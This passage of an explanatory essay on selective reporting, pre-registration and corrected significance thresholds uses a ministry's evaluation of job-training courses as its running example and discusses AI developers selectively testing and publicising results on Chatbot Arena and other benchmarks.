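The ministry can often act without knowing whether the measure was picked for its result, because the other results can show that the presented figure was mostly luck. Suppose the presented result is 2.0 standard errors above zero and the other nine average 0.2. The mean of all ten is 0.38, and if their errors are independent, the standard error of that mean is 0.32. The mean is therefore only 1.2 standard errors above zero, below the 1.645 needed to pass. Correlated errors would make the mean less precise and weaken the case for the course further.

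This reasoning fails if a course really helps people get certificates but does little for their earnings, because certificates will then stand out every year. AI models can also be consistently stronger on some measures than others. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) predicted each model's benchmark scores from a single estimate of its general capability. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. If a developer presented only the coding score, the large gap between it and the other scores would not be due to luck. Whether that gap should count against the developer depends on whether the policymaker is buying the model for programming or as a general assistant.

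### Looking for results just above the threshold

A policymaker that handles hundreds of proposals can plot all the presented results and check whether many fall just above the threshold of 1.645 and few just below it. If each provider reports one fixed measure, the number of results should change smoothly across the threshold.

How much selection disturbs this depends on how providers choose. The table gives the ratio for worthless courses with ten independent measures.

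| What each provider presents | Results just above the threshold for each one just below |
|---|---|
| One measure fixed in advance | 1 |
| The best of ten | 1 |
| The first to pass, or the best if none passes | 1.3 |
| The first to pass, or the original measure if none passes | 13 |

A provider that always presents its best result causes no jump in reported results at the threshold, because its choice does not depend on where the threshold is. But it gets worthless courses past the test just as often as a provider that stops at the first passing result. A smooth plot of reported results is therefore weak evidence that nobody is selecting. A sharp jump at the threshold suggests that somebody stopped searching once a result passed, and presented the originally planned measure if none did.

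A jump can also appear when every provider has measured only one thing. If providers with results below the threshold don't apply, or if a journal rejects their papers, the results just below will be missing. This is selection among proposals rather than measures, and it needs a different remedy, because making each provider name its outcome in advance would not bring in those that didn't apply. Rounding can create a smaller jump if people report 1.6 as 2. To tell these explanations apart, the policymaker needs to know how many studies began, which is another reason to keep a register.

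### Private testing on an AI leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that ranks AI language models by public vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical model turns these votes into scores, giving more credit for beating a strong opponent.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that some developers tested many unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena under code names and published only the score of the version they released. The researchers collected thousands of votes between January and March 2025 and identified the developers behind the anonymous models. They traced 27 models to Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and 10 to Google, and found none from academic laboratories.

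Unlike the job-training provider, which chooses among many measures of one course, these developers choose among many versions of a model scored on one measure. If the versions are equally good, the arithmetic is the same as in the provider's case and the winner's advantage is luck. If they differ in quality, part of the advantage is real, because the developer ends up releasing a better model. LMArena, as the website's operator then called itself, made this point in its defence.

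To see how much luck alone could change a score, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model without telling the operator. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap and the difference is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer can exploit this noise by testing many versions. The margins were about 20 points either way. If those are the usual 95% margins, the standard error was about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical models would on average score about 22 points too high.

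The two sides' estimates are further apart. Singh and colleagues report two inconsistent figures from simulations, a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions and about 50 points from testing twenty. LMArena replied that the 100-point figure came from a spread of scores the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The 22-point gain calculated above is closer to LMArena's estimate and would fall with more votes. Both sides have an interest in the answer. Many of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena says Cohere itself tested nine unreleased models there in 2025.

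LMArena's better argument is that the bias fades, because voters keep comparing the winning model after its release and luck from the private tests does not carry over into their votes. This holds only if the developer releases the model it tested, and new votes don't remove an advantage that isn't due to luck. In April 2025, according to the programmer Simon Willison's weblog (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. New votes would not correct for that customisation, since new voters would like the same things. LMArena added the publicly downloadable version to the leaderboard so that people could compare the two.

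Arena has since changed some of its rules, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* says that since September 2025 it has marked a score as preliminary if the developer tested the model anonymously before release. The mark stays until enough new votes arrive. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to a few versions at once, perhaps three. Willison made a similar objection to Arena's first reply, saying that the unpublished scores would help people judge how good a developer's models are. Without those scores, outsiders can't count the attempts or compare the winning version with the rest.

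### A test that found no clear sign

Some of the evidence on AI benchmarks points the other way. Ho and colleagues tested whether developers' scores look inflated on the benchmarks that developers choose to publicise. Their method gives each model a capability rating and each benchmark a difficulty rating, and assumes that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. They can then estimate a model's capability from two sets of benchmarks and compare the estimates.

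They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight large developers had publicly reported a score on it. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later so that the optimized-for benchmarks and the others would be similar in difficulty, which left nine optimized-for benchmarks and ten others. The two sets need a benchmark in common to share a scale, so the team repeated the comparison with different benchmarks in that role.

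On average, models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the benchmarks that developers report. The best models improve by about 0.55 units a year, so the difference equals two or three months of progress. To test whether it could be due to chance, Ho and colleagues split the benchmarks at random many times and measured the difference each time. Random splits often produced differences as large, with p-values between 0.10 and 0.37, so the team found no statistically significant evidence of optimising or strategic reporting.

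The result makes a very large and general inflation unlikely, but the test could have missed a moderate one because random splits of only 19 benchmarks differ a good deal. A rough calculation from the average p-value of 0.22 suggests that the difference would have needed to be one and a half to two times as large, or four to six months of progress, to be significant. The observed difference is in the direction that selection would produce.

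Some choices behind the data also make inflation harder to see. Ho and colleagues left out models heavily tuned for a particular benchmark, because these would distort the estimates of general capability. That makes sense for their main purpose, but it removes the most suspicious cases. If a model had results under several settings, they used the highest, which may raise scores in both sets and hide a difference between them.

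The test is also not well suited to detecting the kind of selection the job-training provider made. It classifies each benchmark once for all models, so a benchmark that one developer reported for one model counts as optimised-for even when another developer left it out because of a bad result. Many of the scores come from tests run by Epoch AI, the research organisation where most of the team works, so a developer that hides a poor score doesn't affect them. A closer test would compare the benchmark scores in each model's release announcement with independent scores for the same model on the benchmarks the announcement left out.

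## Deciding who picks the measure, and when

The ministry would have less to detect if it decided before the study began who picks the measure and when. It could name the measure itself, draw one at random once the work is done, demand all ten results, combine them into one index, or let the provider choose but make it commit before seeing any data. Each option can hold the false pass rate to 5% if no measure has a lasting gap. The options differ in how much the ministry has to know and how many good courses it rejects.

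### Five arrangements

If the ministry announces that it will look only at monthly earnings, the provider can't choose which measure to present. But the ministry then has to know which outcome a good course would improve, and the provider usually knows that better. A course that mainly helps people gain certificates will probably fail an earnings test. A provider that wants to inflate its result also learns from the announcement where to spend money.

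A random draw after the trainees have finished avoids that last problem, because any of the ten outcomes might count. Its weak point is missing data. Suppose the draw falls on employers' ratings, and the provider replies that too few employers answered. If the ministry draws again, any provider with a bad result has a reason to call it missing. One such redraw raises the false pass rate for independent measures from 5% to 9.75%. If the ministry counts a missing result as a failure instead, it punishes providers whose surveys really did get too few answers.

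Requiring data on every outcome makes the missing-data problem worse. If each of the ten outcomes has a 90% chance of being available, independently of the others, only 35% of providers will have all ten. A ministry that requires the full set will reject the other 65% regardless of merit.

An index combines many outcomes into one. Economists usually divide each outcome by its standard deviation and then average the results (Olken 2015, *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans*). The provider can calculate this average for every trainee and compare the two groups on it, so the ordinary standard error already accounts for the correlation between outcomes. Much of the luck specific to each measure cancels out, which makes the index more precise than any single outcome.

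The table shows how often courses pass when all ten results exist and ρ = 0.5. The good course improves every outcome by two standard errors.

| Arrangement | Worthless courses that pass | Good courses that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Provider picks the best result afterwards | 25% | 96% |
| Ministry names one measure, or draws one | 5% | 64% |
| Provider commits to one measure in advance | 5% | 64% |
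| Ministry tests an index of all ten | 5% | 85% |

The index does well here because the course improves every outcome. If a course raises earnings by three standard errors and changes nothing else, it passes a test of earnings 91% of the time and a test of the index only 11% of the time. Olken adds that policymakers may find it hard to act on a change in an index, since the number doesn't show which outcome changed. Somebody also has to decide what goes into the index, and if the provider decides after seeing the results, it can again select the outcomes that favor the course.

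In the table, committing to a measure in advance does no better than drawing one at random, but only because all ten measures respond equally to merit. A provider that knows its course mostly affects earnings can commit to earnings and pass 91% of the time. The ministry doesn't need to know which outcome the course affects, as long as it has proof that the provider chose the measure before seeing the data. A public registry with dated entries can supply that proof for data not yet collected. If the records already exist, as with last year's benefit claims, a dated entry doesn't prove this, because the provider could have looked at them before registering.

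The commitment also has to be precise. Olken's rule of thumb is that two programmers who read the plan should produce the same outcome variable without asking any questions. "Earnings" would fail this test because it leaves open whether to count overtime, whether to include people with no job, and what to do about one trainee who reports £40,000 a month. Researchers can settle some of these details after the data arrive, as long as the data don't yet show who received the treatment. The provider could then learn that hardly any employers had replied, and drop the employers' ratings from its plan, without learning whether its own trainees had done well.

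### How much choice to leave the proposer

The ministry could also let the provider choose after seeing the results, but from a shorter list of measures. Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, studied an informed party that can verifiably disclose some, but not all, of what it knows. They showed that rules limiting its choice of what to disclose can sometimes make the disclosures more informative and lead to better decisions.

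A small example shows why the best amount of choice can lie between none and complete freedom. Suppose that half of all courses are good and half are worthless, and that each measure shows either a clear success or nothing. A good course succeeds on each measure half the time and a worthless one 10% of the time, independently across measures. The ministry renews any course that can show a success on at least one measure from an agreed list.

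With one measure on the list, the ministry renews half the good courses and a tenth of the worthless ones, so 30% of its decisions are wrong. With three, it renews 87.5% of the good courses and 27% of the worthless ones, and the share of wrong decisions falls to 20%. With ten, it renews nearly every good course but also 65% of the worthless ones, and a third of its decisions are wrong. A list of three measures produces the fewest wrong decisions here. If the chance of success on each measure were higher, at 80% for good courses and 50% for worthless ones, a list of one would produce the fewest.

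Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, studied a policymaker who can check only one fact. In one of their examples, a job applicant has held two similar jobs. The employer wants to hire only people whose average performance was good enough, but has time to interview just one previous employer. The applicant knows how well both jobs went and wants to be hired regardless.

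Suppose each performance is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the applicant deserves the job if the two add up to at least 1. Half of all applicants then deserve it. Three rules give these results:

| Rule | Deserving applicants refused | Undeserving applicants hired | All decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer names the job to check and requires 1/2 | 25% | 25% | 1/4 |
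| Applicant names the job to check and must show 2/3 | 11% | 22% | 1/6 |
| Applicant describes both jobs, employer checks one at random | 0% | 50% | 1/4 |

Letting the applicant choose the measure reduces both kinds of mistake, but only because the employer has raised the threshold. If it left the threshold at 1/2, it would hire every deserving applicant and half the undeserving ones, which is no better than the random check.

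Glazer and Rubinstein also prove that no rule can bring the share of mistakes below 1/6 in this example. They sort applicants into groups of three, each with one deserving applicant and two undeserving ones. One of the undeserving applicants matches the deserving one on the first job only, and the other on the second job only. Whichever job the employer checks, one of them could make the same claims as the deserving applicant and pass the check. The employer can avoid hiring that person only by refusing the deserving applicant as well. The probabilities of a mistake for the three applicants therefore add up to at least one, which leads to the limit of 1/6.

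With more facts to check, choosing which one to check at random can lead to fewer wrong decisions. Suppose an applicant has had three jobs, each equally likely to be good or bad, and deserves to be hired if at least two were good. The applicant claims that two particular jobs were good, and the employer tosses a coin to decide which to check, then hires the applicant if that job was good. Only applicants with exactly one good job can deceive the employer, and they succeed half the time, so 3/16 of decisions are wrong, compared with 1/4 under the best rule without a coin toss.

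These results apply only partly to the job-training provider. Glazer and Rubinstein's applicant knows the facts exactly, and those facts make up the applicant's merit, so luck plays no part. The provider's case is similar when each outcome measures a different benefit of the course. When ten outcomes are noisy measures of the same benefit, the problem is closer to the one Kasy and Spiess analyse.

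### When a missing result looks like a hidden one

Kasy and Spiess compare five rules for their two-site example, in which the first result exists with probability 0.9, the second with probability 0.5, and only the proposer knows which it has:

1. **Full data.** The policymaker always sees both results, adds them, divides by √2 and accepts if the answer exceeds 1.645. This is a benchmark, because in practice a result is often missing.
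2. **Naive.** The policymaker applies the same kind of test to whatever the proposer reports, as if nothing else existed.
3. **Conservative.** The policymaker applies the full-data test and refuses anyone who doesn't report both results.
4. **Best without a plan.** The policymaker ignores the second result, which is often missing, and accepts if the first exceeds 1.645.
5. **Best with a plan.** The proposer declares, before seeing any numbers, which results it will have. It must then report all of them, and the policymaker tests their sum.

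The formulas for these rules give the following pass rates, averaged over which results exist. Merit is in standard errors.

| Rule | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | 5.0% | 41% | 88% | over 99% |
| Naive | 7.5% | 36% | 73% | 90% |
| Conservative | 2.3% | 18% | 40% | 45% |
| Best without a plan | 4.5% | 23% | 57% | 82% |
| Best with a plan | 4.8% | 31% | 72% | 90% |

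The rule with a plan accepts almost as many good proposals as the naive rule once merit reaches two standard errors, and it keeps false passes below 5%. The proposer has no reason to lie in its declaration, because it is certain to fail if it claims a result it doesn't have and faces a less powerful test if it leaves out one it does.

Without a plan, the fourth rule is not always the best. Kasy and Spiess say that the best choice depends on what the policymaker expects, and that ignoring the second result is right if the policymaker expects, for example, a merit of 0.3. For a merit of two standard errors, a policymaker would do better to accept either result alone if it exceeds about 1.95. That rule also keeps the false pass rate within 5%, and it accepts 60% of such proposals instead of 57%, still well below the 72% that a plan allows.

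The differences grow with the number of results. Kasy and Spiess repeat the comparison with ten results whose probabilities of existing run evenly from 0.5 to 0.9. The naive rule passes close to half of all worthless proposals. This is more than the 40% that pass when the proposer picks the best of ten single measures, even though some results are now missing, because the proposer can also pool any group of results that looks good together. All ten results exist only 2.4% of the time, so the conservative rule rejects nearly every proposal.

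### Why reporting more must never hurt

Suppose the proposer's two results are 2.0 and −1.0. Under the naive rule, the first result passes alone, but the two together give 0.71 and fail. The proposer will therefore report only the first and claim there is no second. In practice this pair passes every time, even if the policymaker wrote the rule to reject it.

Kasy and Spiess prove that this limits every rule the policymaker could write. Under any rule, the proposer will submit the subset of its results with the best chance of acceptance. Having an extra result can't reduce that chance, because the proposer can always leave it out. So a rule works as written only if reporting more results never lowers the chance of acceptance, a condition economists call monotonicity.

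A plan adds a second condition: the proposer must do best by honestly reporting what it knows before the data arrive. The same condition defines the proper scoring rules that statisticians use to reward forecasters. Under these rules, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% scores best, on average, by saying 70%. Without a report before the data arrive, the policymaker can't use the proposer's expertise, because a proposer that has seen the results will claim whatever expertise favours those results.

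If a hypothesis test is monotone, leaving results out never helps a proposal pass. A worthless proposal is then most likely to pass when all the results are available, so the policymaker only has to keep the false pass rate at or below 5% in that case. Within that limit, both sides want good proposals to pass as often as possible. The policymaker can therefore let the proposer register any test that would be valid if all the data were available.

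The policymaker then has to decide what to do when some results are missing. Let t be the registered test, which gives a probability of acceptance for every possible full set of results X. If the proposer reports only a subset I, the policymaker accepts with probability

b = the lowest value of t(X′) among all full sets X′ that agree with the reported results

In other words, it assumes the worst about anything unreported. If the registered test adds up earnings and employers' ratings, and the ratings are missing, they could have been bad enough to sink any earnings figure, so the course fails. If the test uses earnings alone, missing ratings don't matter. If it accepts a very high result on either measure, good earnings still pass without the ratings. (Where the threshold should go in a test of this last kind is the subject of the next section.)

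### Finding the best plan

The proposer still has to choose which test to register. Including a measure that will probably exist adds power, but if it turns out to be missing, the whole proposal may fail. Kasy and Spiess express this choice as a linear programme, a type of problem that computers can solve efficiently. Glazer and Rubinstein had found their optimal rules the same way.

The unknowns are the probability of acceptance for each report the proposer might make. The proposer maximises its average chance of acceptance, given what it believes about merit and which results will exist. Every probability must lie between 0 and 1, worthless proposals must pass at most 5% of the time when all the data are available, and leaving out a result must never raise the chance of acceptance.

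The solution lies at a corner of the region that these constraints allow, so the proposer need only consider tests that accept some sets of results, reject others, and accept any remaining ones with a single fixed probability. If the proposer already knows which results it will have, the solution is the classical likelihood-ratio test, in which the policymaker accepts when the results are sufficiently more probable under the proposer's expectations than if the proposal had no merit.

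Kasy and Spiess try this out on an experiment by DellaVigna and Pope, who paid people online to press buttons and compared ways of motivating them. Before the results came out, 208 academic experts forecast the effect of each method. Kasy and Spiess use these forecasts as the proposer's beliefs and imagine a smaller study of two treatments, with 100 people in each group. One pays four cents per 100 presses, and the other gives a 1% chance of winning a dollar.

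If the proposer is sure that it will have both results, the best plan has an average power of 0.52. A standard joint test of the two effects is much easier to write down and has an average power of 0.50, so the proposer loses little by using it.

Uncertainty about whether the data will exist lowers power far more. If the first result exists with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.7, the power of the best plan falls to 0.32. The best simple plan ignores the first treatment and reaches 0.26. Registering the joint test would yield only about 0.18, because both results exist only 35% of the time. These figures only illustrate the method, since the spread of opinion among 208 experts is not the same as one proposer's uncertainty. But they suggest that a provider should be wary of committing to a survey it may not complete.

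### The case against pre-registration

Economists disagree about how strictly journals should require plans. Olken's main objection is that a typical paper contains a chain of questions, each of which depends on the previous answer. If a paper has ten follow-up tables and each could come out positive, zero or negative, a complete plan would have to cover 59,049 (3^10) possible regressions. Some early plans ran to more than 50 pages, and researchers spent their effort on analyses that turned out not to matter.

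Plans can also block valid discoveries. Olken gives the example of an after-school tutoring programme whose evaluators name test scores as their main outcome. They find no effect on scores but a large fall in dropouts. Under the logic of a plan, policymakers should trust that fall much less than if the evaluators had named dropout rates beforehand. A new trial could in principle confirm the result, but money for a second trial is scarce in the social sciences. *In Praise of Moderation* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2020) warns that strict adherence to plans could prevent some experiments and leave interesting observations unreported.

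Olken also doubts that the problem is large enough to justify these drawbacks. A study of more than 50,000 results in leading economics journals found more than expected just past the thresholds for significance. From this, Olken roughly calculates an actual error rate of about 7%, against a nominal 5%. The study found no such excess in randomised trials. This evidence is limited because a researcher who always reports the best of several results causes no jump at the threshold. Olken's other evidence is harder to explain by selection. In 18 recent field experiments, the significant main results averaged 3.18 standard errors from zero, and a worthless course choosing among ten measures would reach that level less than 1% of the time.

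In *Pre-analysis Plans Have Limited Upside, Especially Where Replications Are Feasible*, Coffman and Niederle (2015) favour repeating studies over pre-analysis plans. They argue that three to five replications correct very mistaken beliefs, even if some of the replications are biased or badly designed. The argument works well for laboratory experiments, which researchers can rerun in weeks. The ministry would have to wait for a new intake of trainees for each replication, and meanwhile decide whether to keep paying for the course.

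Most of these objections concern academic research and apply less to a ministry's check. The ministry only has to decide whether to renew, so the plan needs one outcome and a few definitions. Olken recommends pre-registration where a partner has a vested interest in the outcome. He remarks that economics has no equivalent of the drug trials in which billions of dollars may depend on one p-value, but the provider's position is closer to a drug company's than to an academic researcher's.

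Kasy and Spiess's theory reaches a similar conclusion about when plans are needed. They prove that if the proposer and the policymaker want the same thing, the policymaker can reach the best decision without any message in advance. A plan is useful only when the proposer has both private information and a conflict of interest. This fits Olken's view that most academic researchers are not trying to deceive anyone, but it gives no reason to exempt a proposer whose income depends on the answer from writing a plan.

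An earlier paper, *Rationalizing Pre-Analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2022), treats cost more fully, in a different model. There, each measure is either a success or a failure, and the proposer bears a cost for every result it reports. If reporting one result costs a fifth of what acceptance is worth, the proposer will report at most five, so the policymaker can't ask for more than five successes.

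Suppose a worthless course succeeds on each measure half the time. If the provider can choose from ten measures, it will have at least five successes to show 62% of the time, so five successes are weak evidence that the course works. If the provider must name six measures in advance and the ministry ignores all others, the worthless course will succeed on at least five only 11% of the time. A course that succeeds on each measure 90% of the time would still do so 89% of the time. Requiring a plan that names the measures in advance is worthwhile when the proposer has many measures and reporting is burdensome. When the proposer has few measures and little private information, the policymaker may do better without a plan.

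That answer covers the cost of reporting results but not the cost of writing the plan, which Kasy and Spiess acknowledge their later model leaves out. The study itself may also become more expensive. *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* (2025) compares an experiment with a plan to an observational study whose findings the researcher can manipulate. It favours the experiment when the observational study costs the researcher little enough, but treats the experiment's expense as a drawback.

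Researchers can also report surprise findings without letting them decide the case. Banerjee and colleagues suggest a short public report that gives the results the plan called for, as far as possible, separate from the final paper, where researchers can explore freely. The ministry could likewise base renewal on the registered outcome and treat an unexpected rise in certificates as a reason to fund another study.

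Anderson and Magruder (2017), in *Split-Sample Strategies for Avoiding False Discoveries*, examine a different compromise, dividing the data into one sample for exploring and another for confirming. The provider could search through half its trainees for the most promising outcome, then test that outcome on the other half, which the ministry would have kept back. Because the test uses only half the trainees, an effect of two standard errors in the full sample shrinks to 1.4, and power falls from 64% to 41%. The method therefore suits a provider that doesn't know which outcome its course improves.

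### What the proposer knows before committing

Pre-registration stops a proposer from choosing a measure because it got lucky, since the proposer must commit before seeing the results, but it doesn't prevent a choice based on what the proposer already knows. Suppose the provider has learned over the years that employers' ratings have a lasting gap of one standard error, enough for a worthless course to pass 26% of the time. The provider can register those ratings before the course begins, follow the plan exactly and report everything it promised, and anyone who checks the report against the registry will find nothing wrong.

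Kasy and Spiess exclude this case by assumption. Their proposer may know more than the policymaker about the likely size of the effect and about which results will exist. But for a given merit, the results follow the same distribution whatever the proposer knows, so the proposer can't know that one measure flatters the course. Their guarantee that a registered test keeps false passes within 5% requires the policymaker to have the right distribution of results for a worthless proposal. The policymaker doesn't have it if a measure has a lasting gap that only the proposer knows about.

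Here the arrangements that don't use the provider's knowledge do better. If one of the ten measures has this gap and the ministry draws a measure at random, worthless courses pass 7% of the time on average. An index of all ten at ρ = 0.5 gives almost the same rate, because averaging shrinks the gap to a tenth of its size. But a ministry that takes the choice away from the provider also loses the provider's knowledge of which outcome the course improves. It could compromise by asking the provider to nominate three measures in advance and drawing one of them after the course. If one of the three has the gap, a worthless course passes 12% of the time.

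## Setting the threshold when selection is expected

The ministry could also let the provider choose any measure after seeing its results, but set a higher threshold. The provider then needs no plan, and it can still use what it knows about its course. But the ministry has to work out how much higher to set the threshold, which depends on how many measures the provider could choose from and how strongly the measures' errors are correlated.

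### Restoring the 5% rate for ten measures

Suppose the ten measures have independent errors and no lasting gaps, and a worthless course passes on each of them with probability p. All ten fall short with probability (1 − p)^10. The ministry wants this to be 95%, so

p = 1 − 0.95^(1/10) = 0.0051

A normal error exceeds 2.57 standard errors about 0.51% of the time. The threshold therefore rises from 1.645 to 2.57 standard errors. If the standard error is £20, this is a rise from £32.90 to about £51 a month.

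A common shortcut, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of measures. For ten measures, that gives 0.5% each and a threshold of 2.58, which is almost the same. The correction keeps the chance of a false pass within 5% however the errors are correlated, because ten chances of 0.5% can't add up to more than 5%.

If the errors are positively correlated, the ministry can ask for less. These are the thresholds at which the formula for correlated measures gives a false pass rate of 5%:

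| Measures to choose from (K) | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.645 | 1.645 | 1.645 |
| 2 | 1.95 | 1.92 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 2.32 | 2.23 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 2.57 | 2.45 | 2.08 |
| 50 | 3.08 | 2.88 | 2.29 |

At ρ = 0.5, a course with a merit of two standard errors passes the higher threshold of 2.45 about 78% of the time, compared with 64% on one measure fixed in advance. Worthless courses pass 5% of the time under both rules. So a ministry that knows K and ρ can let the provider choose here and accept more good courses without accepting more worthless ones. In the earlier example where one proposal in ten has merit, about 67% of the courses that pass the higher threshold are good, compared with 31% at the old threshold and 64% under one fixed measure.

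An index of all ten outcomes does better still if the course improves every outcome equally. If the course raises only earnings, by three standard errors, a provider that picks its best result passes the higher threshold 71% of the time. It would pass 11% of the time with the index, and 91% if it had committed to earnings. The higher threshold is therefore a reasonable choice when neither side knows beforehand which outcome the course will improve.

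### Guessing how much choice the provider had

These thresholds hold the false pass rate at 5% only if the ministry estimates K correctly. Suppose it sets the threshold at 2.57 for ten independent measures, but the provider actually had fifty. Fifty measures are five sets of ten, each with a 5% chance of a false pass, so the false pass rate is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. At ρ = 0.5, using the ten-measure threshold of 2.45 with fifty measures gives a false pass rate of about 14%.

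Guessing too high also makes honest providers fail more often. If a course has a merit of two standard errors and its provider measured only earnings, the provider has a 29% chance of passing a threshold of 2.57, compared with 64% at 1.645.

K depends on how many ways each outcome can be analysed, as well as on the number of outcomes. If the provider can measure each of its ten outcomes after six months or after a year, and can include or leave out people who dropped out, it has forty candidate measures. Many of them will be nearly identical, so K is between ten and forty. The ministry can avoid most of this guesswork by publishing a list of ten exactly defined measures and accepting a high result on any of them. It then knows that K is at most ten, and the provider can still choose a measure after seeing the data.

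The ministry might also misjudge the correlation. If it assumes ρ = 0.9 and sets the threshold at 2.08, but the errors are independent, 17% of worthless courses pass. Assuming independence when the errors are correlated does much less harm. With ten measures at ρ = 0.5, the threshold for independent errors lets through just under 4% of worthless courses. It also lets through 74% of courses with a merit of two standard errors, compared with 78% under the threshold for the correct correlation. A ministry without good data on the correlations should probably treat the errors as independent and accept that slightly fewer good courses will pass.

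A higher threshold doesn't correct for a lasting gap between a measure and merit. If one of ten independent measures overstates merit by one standard error, the false pass rate at a threshold of 2.57 is 10%. With four times as much data, the same gap equals two standard errors, and the rate rises to 32%.

### When a higher threshold leads to more attempts

The calculation so far assumes K is fixed, but a provider that fails might run the study again in another town and present the better result. A stricter threshold makes each attempt more likely to fail, so a provider determined to pass will make more attempts. A ministry that counts attempts under the old threshold and corrects for that number will therefore correct too little.

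McCloskey and Michaillat (2024), in *Critical Values Robust to P-hacking*, calculate a threshold that allows for this response. In their model, a researcher collects a sample, tests it and, if the result is not significant, collects another independent sample of the same size. Because a significant result is more rewarding than an insignificant one, the researcher continues until a test succeeds or time runs out. The working-paper version, *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values* (2022), notes that the limit could equally be money or stamina.

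Let γ be the probability that the researcher can complete any given attempt before the limit, and p the probability that a worthless proposal passes on one completed attempt. Let F be the false pass rate among researchers who complete at least one attempt. Then

F = p + (1 − p) · γ · F

The proposal passes at once with probability p. Otherwise the researcher completes another attempt with probability γ, and is then in the same position as before. Solving for F gives

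F = p / (1 − γ(1 − p))

To hold F at the intended rate α, the policymaker needs

p = α(1 − γ) / (1 − αγ)

Because αγ is small, this is close to (1 − γ)α. If researchers can complete 80% of their attempts, each attempt should therefore be tested at about one fifth of the nominal level. For a nominal 5%, the exact value of p is 1.04% and the threshold is 2.31, while the one-fifth rule gives 1% and 2.33.

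The formula has the same form as a Bonferroni correction. It divides 5% by the average number of attempts on a worthless proposal, but it uses the average researchers make once the new threshold is in force, which is 4.8. Under the old threshold of 1.645 they would make 4.2 attempts on average, and 21% of worthless proposals would pass.

McCloskey and Michaillat take the 80% figure from a 2008 review by Dwan and colleagues, which covered 16 projects that followed medical studies from approval to publication. Of 4,563 approved studies with a known fate, 14.4% never began. Of those that began and were no longer running, 6.6% had stopped before any analysis. Together, these figures mean that about 80% of approved studies were completed.

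At this value of γ, the change in behaviour makes little difference. A policymaker who ignored it and set the new significance level by dividing 5% by the 4.2 attempts made under the old threshold would get a false pass rate of 5.7%. The change matters much more when researchers can repeat a study almost indefinitely. If γ is 99%, the same method gives a false pass rate of 23%. As γ approaches 100%, the required threshold grows without limit, because somebody who can always try again will eventually pass any fixed test.

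Moderate errors in γ don't change the threshold much. It is 2.16 if researchers can complete 70% of their attempts and 2.56 if they can complete 90%. A threshold of 2.56 corresponds to testing at about the 0.5% level, which Benjamin and colleagues proposed in 2018 for claims of new discoveries, in place of the usual 5%.

The calibration is less convincing than the derivation. It uses the share of approved studies that never finish as the chance that a researcher who has just finished one study could not finish another. Many approved studies may fail to start because a grant falls through, which is little evidence about a team that already has its staff and funding. But a second clinical trial can be much harder to pay for than the first. The true γ for repeated attempts could therefore be well above or below 80%.

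It also doesn't describe the job-training provider very well. Once the provider has its ten outcomes, looking at the next one takes no time or money, so γ is close to 100% until the list runs out. A threshold of 2.31 is right for about five independent measures. With ten, 10% of worthless courses pass if the errors are independent, and 7% pass if ρ = 0.5. If the ministry knows the length of the list, it should base the threshold on that instead of the one-fifth rule.

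But McCloskey and Michaillat's threshold is useful when the policymaker can't count the attempts. They show that it still keeps false passes within 5% if successive results are positively correlated, as when a researcher pools old and new data, removes outliers or tries different regressions. It also works if each attempt takes the researcher time, effort or money. Unlike pre-registration, it covers the case where a researcher registers a plan for every experiment, then presents only the successful experiment and its plan. They suggest that policymakers might use plans and higher thresholds together.

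The rule again disadvantages people who don't repeat their studies. At a threshold of 2.31, a proposal with a merit of two standard errors passes 38% of the time on a single attempt. If its proposer keeps trying and γ is 80%, it passes 75% of the time. The rule therefore rewards proposers for trying repeatedly, whether their proposals are good or bad. A small charity that can afford one evaluation may lose out to a large company that can afford five.

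McCrary, Christensen and Fanelli propose a stricter correction for a different kind of selection, in which researchers leave insignificant results in a file drawer. They would raise the cutoff for a two-sided test from about 2 standard errors to about 3. About 30% of published test statistics in the social sciences fall between the two cutoffs. One way to get a cutoff near 3 is to assume that readers see only results that are significant at the 5% level. For just 5% of the results they see about worthless ideas to pass their own test, its level has to be 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, which corresponds to a cutoff of 3.02. The ministry would need a correction this strong if it heard only from providers that had already passed the ordinary test and wanted to reject 95% of the worthless courses among them.

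### When the best result is better evidence than a random one

After the ministry reset its threshold, its test had more power with the provider's best result from ten measures at ρ = 0.5 than with one measure fixed in advance. Di Tillio and colleagues showed that whether selection has this effect depends on the shape of the error distribution.

The table shows how often a proposal with a merit of two standard deviations passes when the policymaker sets each threshold to keep false passes at 5%. The ten draws are independent, and each error has a standard deviation of one. The Gumbel distribution, which engineers use to model the highest flood in a year, has a longer upper tail than the normal distribution.

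| Distribution of errors | One random draw | Best of ten draws |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 64% | 97% |
| Gumbel | 49% | 49% |
| Exponential | 37% | 32% |

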